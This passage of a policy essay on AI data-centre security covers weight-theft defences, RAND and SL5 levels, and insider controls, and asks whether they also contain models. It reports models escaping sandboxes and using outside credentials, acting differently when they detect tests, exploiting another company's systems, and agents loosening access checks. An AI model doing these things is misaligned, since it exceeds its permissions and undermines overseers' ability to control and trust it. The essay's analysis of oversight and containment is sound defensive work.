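A weakness in this reply is that METR can review Anthropic only with the company's permission. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too many social ties to the company's staff to count as independent. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review altogether. It allowed publication without redactions, but a host should not have to rely on such restraint. A law giving inspectors the right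 to enter, see the evidence and publish their findings would deal with the problem of authority, but not with the shortage of qualified people who have no ties to the industry.

The harsher critics also go somewhat beyond the evidence. A company, rather than a government applying security conditions, withheld the examples and redacted the November assessment, so these cases show that secrecy hampers scrutiny but not that security conditions cause the secrecy. Such conditions could still give a company a legal reason to withhold what it already prefers to withhold, and could make employees more afraid to report a problem. A host can reduce these risks by stating in the conditions which facts are secret and which the company must publish.

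### A government customer that wants limits removed

A government that writes security conditions may also buy AI for its armed forces, and may then see a developer's limits on use as an obstacle. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled publicly over such limits. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude for every lawful use, while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without a human decision.

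After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A supplier that holds to its limits can therefore lose the business quickly, even if it later does well in court.

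The courts ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck one down and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that the Pentagon could still choose to buy AI from other companies. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so Anthropic remained excluded from military contracts. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the decision.

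The appeals court's reasoning supports the harsher critics most. The majority thought it reasonable to designate Anthropic because of its refusal, and cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority thus accepted that a safety limit could be a security risk. Judge Lin had found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

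The order to contractors could have reached as far as Arden. The largest American cloud companies also sell to the Pentagon, so if Arden's operator was one of them and its tenant was Anthropic, the order would have forced it to choose between its military business and its main customer. The host state would have had no part in the quarrel and no say in the outcome. (Brookings' list of risks includes the legal powers of host governments, but the exporting state's powers can be just as disruptive.)

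The best reply comes from Scharre, who argues that armed forces need rules because they want their weapons to work as intended. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because its operators did not understand what the automation was doing. After the second incident, the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Scharre also compares two cyber weapons. Stuxnet infected computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. NotPetya, which Russia released in 2017, had no such safeguards and did $10 billion of damage. A sensible military customer has its own reasons to want models that behave predictably and stop when told to.

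But this reply covers only one of Anthropic's two limits. The company objects to autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough, and a general could share that objection and drop it once the technology improved. Its objection to mass surveillance is about fundamental rights, so a surveillance system that worked perfectly would make matters worse. An army's interest in reliable equipment gives it no reason to accept the limit on surveillance.

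The quarrel was also about how a model could be used, and it gives no evidence that guards, encryption or staff vetting require a developer to remove its safeguards. Security negotiations can add limits on use, as the reported surveillance ban in the Microsoft–G42 agreement suggests. Conflict is most likely when the government that sets the security terms also wants to use the model. Such a host would do better to write its limits on use into law than to leave them in an agreement that its defence ministry can renegotiate.

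### The facts that would settle the disagreement

All these views depend on where serious harm is most likely to come from. Security conditions could deliver most of the safety benefit if most harm would follow from stolen weights and hostile customers, but not if a large share would come from approved customers or from models in the hands of their own developers. The incidents of 2026 show that this second route exists, but they are too few, and came from tests too unlike ordinary use, to show how much of the harm would come from it.

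The rest depends on how particular requirements work in practice. The case for relying on security is stronger if defences against theft also stop a model from escaping, and if checks on customers reveal what they are building. It is weaker if controls on staff stop those who would notice a dangerous run from speaking up, if encryption that protects the weights also hides misuse, or if a duty to report breaches leaves other failures unreported. The milder critics' remedy depends mainly on whether a host state can check what happens inside the machines and make foreign companies comply, since a safety term that nobody can verify adds little to the contract.

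## Whether protecting model weights from theft also contains the model

Containment means keeping a model, and the actions it takes, inside the systems it has permission to use. It could fail at Arden if the tenant's model copied its own weights to a computer elsewhere, or if it left the weights in place and acted on systems it had no permission to use. Defences against theft should work well against self-copying, because the model would have to move the same very large file out of the building as a thief would. They do much less to prevent unauthorised actions, which may need only a short message and a working password.

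### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight protection use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These methods include tricking an employee out of a password, bribery, tampering with equipment before delivery and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the site. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets. A strong defence against one method does not make up for a weak defence against another, so good encryption achieves little if somebody has left an unprotected copy on another machine.

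Each of the five levels is defined by the attacker that a site should be able to stop, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
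| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies, few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

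Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data and weights encrypted in memory, so the machine's operator cannot read them. It is part of a broader change at SL4, where RAND wants purpose-built hardware at the most critical points because it no longer trusts software and general-purpose hardware there. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies.

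The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that weights are not secure until the number of people with access falls to the low tens, but others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. A host government should therefore treat "SL4" as an informed estimate, not a guarantee.

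RAND mostly assumed that the thief would be a foreign state stealing in secret. It warned that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state for operations on their own soil. At a site like Arden, the thief could be the host itself.

RAND limited the study to theft, copying and imitation of the weights, and left out sabotage of the model and misuse by people with legitimate access. It did not offer the levels as a measure of containment, so any containment they provide is a side effect.

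### The draft SL5 standard of 2026

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into specifications that a builder could follow. They wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies and wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. This first draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things companies have to order years ahead.

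The main addition is the "weight enclave", which holds the weights and the chips that work on them directly. The enclaves sit inside the developer's secure network, which has no connection to any outside network. Only code that engineers have tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and hardware caps the amount of data that can leave. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and the developer may not link enclaves in different facilities directly by network, so any transfer too big for the cap travels on encrypted disks.

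Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The UAE's reported plan to disperse its campus would face this problem, because a developer might then have no single site large enough for its biggest training run.

The draft addresses containment more directly than RAND does. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, and say that the defences against it overlap substantially with those against hostile states. This supports the view that security measures also provide safety. However, they say that this version contains no measures specific to misaligned models, and that later versions will probably deal with them more directly.

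They also make the building requirements depend on the threat. They start from the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. A developer applies only some of those rules, and which ones depends on whether it fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage, theft of algorithms and "autonomy threats", meaning models that act on their own. Two sites could therefore both claim to follow the standard but have prepared for different threats, so a host should ask which threats the builder prepared for before accepting that claim.

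The draft also covers incoming data, which RAND's list omits because it covers only theft. Everything from outside is held in a separate staging area while software checks it for content meant to corrupt a model, and people review doubtful cases. This protects safety directly, since a model trained on poisoned data could become dangerous without anyone stealing it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

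Containment is a harder question because the boundary around what the model does is looser than the one around its weights. The main intended customer is a developer whose models do AI research largely by themselves, writing and running experiments. Those experiments run in confined environments outside the enclaves, in the wider secure network. Their code does not need the full human review that enclave code gets, which is sensible because research would otherwise be very slow. The network has no link to the internet, so a model that broke out of its confined environment would still be stuck inside the developer's network. But that network may include offices and data centres in other cities, as well as the research that a misaligned model might try to sabotage.

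According to Foresight Institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart*, part of the aim of her work is to contain loss-of-control risks long enough for researchers to find technical ways to align the models.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are so large. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation the way an engineer could an algorithm. They are also harder to smuggle out over a network.

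A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the outgoing link gives the time a thief needs to send a terabyte, if the thief can use the whole link. The last column assumes that an English word and the space after it take six bytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Text the same link could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | About 200 million words per second |
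| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | About 200,000 words per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2½ years | About 2,000 words per second |

At 10 gigabits per second, the weights would be gone before anyone could respond to an alarm. A nine-day transfer leaves time to stop the theft only if somebody is monitoring the link. RAND observes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would also cut the transfer time to a quarter.

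At 100 kilobits per second, stealing the weights is hardly worthwhile, because it would take two and a half years and the model would be obsolete by then. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, as Egan reported, anyone could by that time train an equally capable model with about a fourteenth of the original computing power.

The strictest limit in the table delays a thief copying the weights by years, but it barely slows a short message. A list of passwords or a small malicious program might take up 10 kilobytes, which would get through in less than a second. A model could also send an instruction to an outside computer with almost no delay, so other controls are needed to limit its actions.

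A strict cap also greatly restricts ordinary use. If each user receives 50 words per second, a link of 100 kilobits per second can serve about 40 people at a time. That might be enough for a research team, but Arden's tenant could not run a regional service through it. RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits on output. Some called them incredibly useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous. Given these numbers, each camp could be right about a different site. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by covering only models that a developer trains and uses internally, with no public service.

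They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave. Overseers often read that reasoning for signs that a model is misbehaving. Those working outside the enclave would lose some of their evidence to this measure against theft, so a developer that adopts it should do its monitoring inside.

### Measures that also face inward

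The other measures can be sorted the same way, by asking whether each would still work if the threat were already inside the machines.

| Measure | Effect on a thief | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Makes copying slow | Makes self-copying slow, but lets short messages through |
| Separated networks | Cuts off remote attack | Confines its actions to the systems still connected |
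| Tight credentials and two-person approval | A stolen password opens little | It can reach little, and cannot approve its own requests |
| Signed code only | Keeps hostile programs away from the weights | Keeps its own programs away from the weights |
| Fences, guards and double-door entrances | Keeps intruders out | None |
| Shielding against electronic eavesdropping | Stops outsiders picking up signals from the equipment | Almost none |
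| Confidential computing | Stops the operator reading the weights | None on what it does with its access |

The measures in the first four rows both protect the weights from theft and help contain the model. They make up a substantial part of SL4 and SL5, which is the best evidence for the view that a secure site is also a contained one. The measures in the last three rows only protect against theft. They still help with safety, because a stolen model no longer has its developer's filters, but a host could spend heavily on them without containing the model. They are also the easiest to inspect. An official can inspect a fence in an afternoon, while finding out which passwords a model can use takes someone who understands the tenant's software.

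Even the first four face inward only if the developer treats the model as a user that might misbehave. Tight credentials do nothing when a busy researcher lets the model work under the researcher's own account. Separate networks are less separate if the model helps to maintain the software that separates them, and Thiergart and colleagues expect models to take on critical security engineering. A hardware cap is more dependable here than a firewall, because no amount of clever programming makes the hardware faster. (Vetting staff, another outward-looking measure, is no use against a model, which has no criminal record to check.)

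Some of these measures slow safety research. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so under the draft standard they would work inside an enclave. Interactive coding is forbidden there, and they would have to get every program tested and signed before running it. A strict limit on how many people have access could exclude some researchers altogether. As a compromise, RAND suggests a restricted interface that lets many people use the weights but makes them hard to copy. That would suit routine experiments better than the exploratory work that tends to produce unexpected findings.

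### Data centres built for one model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 sites that are about as isolated as a data center can be. They run finished models and do no training. Each site is divided into strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would keep the equipment as simple as possible and prove mathematically that its most sensitive components, and the rules for passing data between the parts, work as specified.

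RAND says that companies could build such a site today with proven technology. This is a big change from its 2024 view of SL5, though the task is also narrower, since running a finished model needs far less flexibility than training a new one.

The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these restrictions rule out most commercial uses and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The restrictions mostly help with containment. A model with no route to the internet cannot attack systems there, and fixed software gives the model little chance to install new tools.

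However, fixed software would also delay urgent changes if the developer found a dangerous fault in the model or a new way past its filters. A host could reasonably ask for an emergency procedure to switch the model off, even when nobody can repair it quickly. At Arden, a site like this might make a good annex for a few government users, but it could not replace the main halls, whose customers increasingly want models that browse, write code and use other companies' services.

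### Where companies stand

There is little public information about actual security. In a later report on protecting algorithms, RAND judged that the measures at its lower levels are close to industry best practice and that most frontier developers might already be using them. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2. IAPS warned that the AI data centres now being built are not on course to withstand advanced state attackers, and that the many sites planned outside the West will be especially exposed.

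Companies have announced improvements without giving outsiders much to check. OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities, the top category in its own framework, in its then forthcoming Astra model. It also said it had scaled up the testing of its safeguards and its security controls to match. Anthropic's August risk report treats weight security and sandboxing as separate defences, which is sensible because the two can fail independently.

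IAPS made four proposals for closing the gap, drawing on input from 21 experts:

- a security standard written specifically for AI data centres, starting with current best practice and rising in stages to protection against states;
- public money for neglected research, such as preventing the removal of weights and stopping chips from leaking secrets through their electrical emissions;
- sharing of information about incidents and near misses between companies and governments;
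- moving the supply of key components out of China.

The standard and the research on removing weights would also help contain the model if they were designed with that in mind. Moving supply chains would mainly keep out foreign sabotage. Work on a standard has begun. Besides the SL5 draft, the US standards agency NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July, a draft threat and gap analysis with basic recommendations. Five months earlier, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had covered similar ground. It counts both hostile states and sophisticated insiders among the threats. There is still no finished, official standard that a host could copy into a licence or contract.

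The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the closest thing to an official text that covers both theft and containment. Companies that sign it commit to protecting their most capable models throughout the models' lifecycle. They must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They track everywhere unreleased weights are stored, encrypt the weights, restrict access to them, and harden the software that handles them, for example by limiting its output. The code also counts a model that copies itself out or commits sabotage as an insider threat, and lists sandboxes among the remedies. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same ends, and the code does not set a RAND security level.

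The code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download. This makes sense for theft, because nobody gains much by stealing the weaker model, but less sense for containment. A mediocre model with the passwords to a power company's network can do a lot of damage even if better models are publicly available. A host that borrows the European text should drop the exemption for the parts about sandboxes and sabotage.

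No developer seems to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights since December 2025, though RAND knew of one earlier leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the defences work because, according to IAPS, most AI companies have no duty to report a breach. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023. Many of RAND's national-security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

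Most of the failures that became public in 2026 came from models' actions rather than theft of their weights. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and in the July incident in which OpenAI's models exploited systems at the AI company Hugging Face, models caused problems on other people's computers that even perfect protection against weight theft would not have prevented.

### How fast the attacker is improving

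RAND's levels depend on what different attackers can do, and those capabilities are changing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. It reported that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and on average completed 22 of the 32 steps.

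By December two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median cost was $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

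The test was in some ways easier than a real attack because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. But the trend does not depend on this one result. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

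A level that RAND calibrated in 2024 against criminal gangs may therefore no longer stop a gang that gets hold of a model like this without its safeguards. One way to get such a model is to steal its weights, so one theft could make the next easier. Conditions at a site like Arden should name the attacker to be stopped and require regular review of the measures, because a fixed list will go out of date during the building's life.

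The result matters at least as much for containment. A model that can break into a hardened network from outside may soon be running inside one, with a legitimate account. It may not try to get out, but the developer can no longer assume that a software barrier will hold merely because skilled people would need weeks to get past it. Zero Energy was a company network, so the result provides little evidence about data diodes or a hardware cap on outgoing data. If anything, it strengthens the case for both.

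### Sandbox tests of Claude

Whether a model would try to escape is a separate question, on which Anthropic has some evidence. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks inside a sandbox, which limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. The testers deliberately weaken the sandbox and leave something outside it that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

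Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, seem to concern that further step. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports this improvement, along with greater skill at finding security flaws, which makes the new model better equipped to escape even though it is less inclined to do so.

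The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good news about the model but no evidence for security conditions. The sandbox was weak by design, so the fall must come from how the models behave. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment cut reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%, and one remedy they discuss is to describe the sandbox and its rules to the model. That remedy would not prevent theft, because explaining the rules does not stop a thief.

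A rate of 3.1% is also high enough to matter on a busy site. If, for illustration, one ordinary task in a thousand offered a temptation like those in the test, a service that ran a million tasks a day would have about 31 cases a day of a model using something it should have left alone. Most would probably be harmless, such as borrowing a file to finish a job, but a host would want to know about the rest.

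The model may also behave worse than the figures suggest. In a separate set of Anthropic's behavioural tests, Mythos 5.2 seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and to act differently as a result, in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) rightly complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that, in its risk report this August, Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

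### Evidence that would settle the question

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to test whether the same secure site can both keep thieves out and keep a model in. A developer could build a copy of a weight enclave, fill it with dummy weights the size of a real model's, and pay a team of experts to try to steal them. It could then put a very capable model inside, with the accounts and tools it would normally have, and instruct it to get out. The testers would count how often the dummy weights left the enclave and, separately, how often the model reached something it had no permission to use.

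If the defences kept the weights in place and also stopped the model from reaching other systems, a host could rely on its security conditions for most of the containment it needs. If they only kept the weights in place, as the arithmetic on short messages suggests, the host would need separate conditions on sandboxes, credentials and internet access. Repeating the experiment with one defence switched off at a time would show which of them matter. Security specialists would learn from this too, because RAND's experts agreed far more about which measures belong at each level than about which measures matter most. The experiment need not be very expensive, because RAND already expects an SL4 site to stage attempts to remove its own weights.

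An experiment that instructs a model to escape would show what the model can do, but not what it would do unprompted. To learn that, outsiders need records from ordinary work showing how many tasks the models ran, how often they exceeded their permissions, whether any weights moved and which barrier failed. The public incidents of 2026 suggest that unauthorised actions are the more common problem, but they came from tests in which the models could reach the internet and no weight enclave was in place. Arden's host could ask the tenant for such records as a condition of the site, along with two separate promises about where the weights may go and what the model may reach.

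## Whether insider-threat controls also serve safety

An insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access, can break any promise about where Arden's weights may go or what its model may reach. The usual controls serve both security and safety well against a lone employee who acts against the company. They do much less for safety when the company itself wants to turn off a safeguard, and some make it harder for staff and inspectors to find out and report it.

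### Who counts as an insider

| Insider at Arden | What they can reach | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff in California | The model, its filters and its training code, by remote login | A researcher copies the weights, or runs the model without its filters |
| Cloud engineers | The machines that hold the model | An engineer reads the weights from memory, or lends out chips for a run that nobody records |
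| Local contractors | Doors, cables, cooling and spare parts | An electrician fits an altered component |
| Neighbouring tenants | Shared networks and software and, in some buildings, the next rack | A tenant uses a software flaw to look into the developer's systems |
| AI agents with their own accounts | Whatever those accounts allow | An agent weakens a check that slows its work |

Some of the remote staff may not be who they claim to be. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, warns that states recruit existing employees and also get their own people hired. North Korean operatives have won American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some rely on "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the company's laptops running so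 that the worker seems to be there. Arden's tenant works remotely, so a false hire could reach its machines without passing a guard.

Other insiders join in good faith and betray their employer later. Linwei Ding became a Google engineer in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account. The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models. During the same period he discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up and then began founding another.

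A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing.

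Vetting Ding in 2019 would probably have found little, since the thefts began three years later. A search for links to the Chinese government might also have failed, since the judge saw no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The second job and the uploads were better warning signs, and spotting them requires repeated checks and someone to review the logs.

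Other tenants are a security risk mainly in colocation sites, where several companies keep their own servers in one building. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, put these sites at more than 90% of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American company could be training its best model inches from a Chinese tenant's rack, and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are. Short-term local contractors swap servers constantly, which gives a spy many chances to plant a device or an altered part. Arden's smaller customers rent chips rather than floor space, so they have no reason to enter the building, though a software flaw might still let one of them see another's work. Keeping hostile tenants out is worthwhile, but it does almost nothing to address misuse or loss of control.

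### One repair at Arden

Suppose a server running the tenant's model develops a memory fault, and a cloud engineer asks for administrator access to fix it. Without further controls, the engineer could use that access to copy the weights, switch off the filter that screens users' requests, or start a second copy of the model for private use.

| Control | Copying the weights | Switching off the filter, or running a secret copy |
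|---|---|---|
| Vetting: checking a person's identity, finances and ties | May reveal debts or a foreign paymaster | Little effect, because someone impatient with a filter can have a spotless record |
| Least access: giving each account only what the job needs | The developer clears the machine before the repair, so there is nothing to copy | There is no filter to switch off and no model to run |
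| Two-person approval | A thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague | The colleague must also understand what the filter is for |
| Logging | A large outgoing transfer stands out | Works only if the log also covers settings and chip use |
| Separation of duties: giving nobody control of a whole process | The engineer cannot erase the record of the transfer | The team that wants faster answers does not control the filter |

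Least access is the most useful control because it protects against all three without anyone guessing the engineer's motives. Vetting is the most one-sided control. The other three can serve both security and safety, but only if someone designs them to.

The table also assumes that the engineer is acting against the company's wishes. A thief nearly always is, but someone who disables a safeguard may be following orders. For example, a manager may want the filter off for a large customer who has complained about refusals. Under two-person approval, both people then sign, and the log records an authorised change. Secret use raises the same problem when the user is senior enough to approve it. For safety, the second approver therefore has to be someone the first person's manager cannot overrule, and a copy of the log should go to someone outside the company.

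### Agents that hold credentials

An AI agent with its own account can make the same request as the cloud engineer, but faster. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic developer, reconstructed from public documents, whose agents can change its code and infrastructure. It assumes that the developer already has sensible controls, such as requiring several people to approve access to sensitive resources and normally having a human review an agent's code before it goes into use.

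Losing company secrets is different from losing human control over the company's own systems. The loss of control can be gradual. Reviewers look at one change at a time, so a long run of harmless-looking changes can loosen an access policy even though nobody approved the overall result. The public documents also name someone who can widen an agent's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. The companies may have such a person, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, but a host government can't assume they do.

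Security and safety also differ in how quickly monitoring must catch a problem. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough. That delay leaves ample time to stop someone from copying the weights over a slow link if the copy takes nine days, but an agent that takes one action per second would have taken 1,800 actions before anyone looked.

Two-person approval rules also need to be rewritten for agents. If one agent makes a request and another copy of the same model approves it, the two may share whatever fault prompted the request. Human approvers get used to saying yes. A sensible rule would let agents approve routine steps but require a named person to approve any change to a filter, a log or an agent's own permissions.

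The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to take agents at least as seriously as spies. They ranked rules for what agents may do third among all priorities for importance. Stronger background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. (One of the authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, which the paper discloses.)

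### Passports and inspectors

Commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues propose adapting the much deeper checks that governments use for security clearances, which look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They add that overly restrictive rules can slow research and put off talented people.

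The harder problem abroad is deciding who counts as foreign. With rare exceptions, only American citizens can get a US security clearance. If Arden's conditions required one, almost everyone the cloud company hires locally would be ineligible, and so would the host government's inspectors. The reported terms of Microsoft's UAE licence are narrower, but they also exclude people from certain countries, however trustworthy those people are.

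Nationality rules have some security value. A ban on Chinese nationals would have kept Ding out of Google, but it would also have excluded many honest colleagues. At Arden, a rule admitting only Americans to the machine rooms would exclude the people with the strongest reason to ask whether the model is safe for the host country. The host would then have to rely on an American company's account of what happens in those rooms.

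Joint vetting would be better than letting the host vet everyone, because the host's own intelligence service might want the weights. Each government would check its own citizens against an agreed list of risks, and the other could object to an individual for a stated reason within a fixed time. Objections would need these limits because an unlimited American veto would in effect let the United States choose the host's inspectors.

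Independent evaluators need the same kind of access. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies. US policymakers are therefore coming to accept that some outsiders need an insider's access. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe no such access for a host state's evaluators.

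### Secrecy, surveillance and whistleblowers

Stricter security also limits what insiders know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats compartmentalisation, or giving each person only part of the picture, as the central way to protect research ideas. Its two highest levels of protection may also involve limits on researchers' travel and communication. There is good reason for these measures, since the experts consulted for the paper thought spying through people was highly feasible for attackers of every skill level. But an engineer who sees only a fragment of a training run may not realise that the whole is dangerous, and one who can't talk to outsiders can't check a suspicion with them.

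Surveillance of staff has a similar drawback. Software meant to catch employees about to leave with company secrets searches for unusual downloads, access to files from other people's projects, and messages to outsiders. Someone gathering evidence for a regulator may do all of these things. Employees know the software can't distinguish between the two, which may deter them from gathering such evidence.

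Employees of AI companies have had financial and contractual reasons to keep quiet. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained publicly that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

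California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents who report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. The danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The legislature removed protection for contractors before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law covers only employees whose contracts fall under California law and does not protect outside evaluators.

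At Arden, this would protect some of the tenant's researchers in California and probably nobody in the building. A company that only hosts other firms' models is not a frontier developer. Some cloud companies also train frontier models, but the law appears to protect their employees' reports only about the company's own activities, not its tenant's. Even a protected researcher may report only to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, not to a foreign regulator. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the US government, so a federal security agreement could override it.

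New York's new AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 without whistleblower protections. Legislators removed them from the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Act also leaves out companies that only host models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's and covers contractors, but a technician on another continent would struggle to use it.

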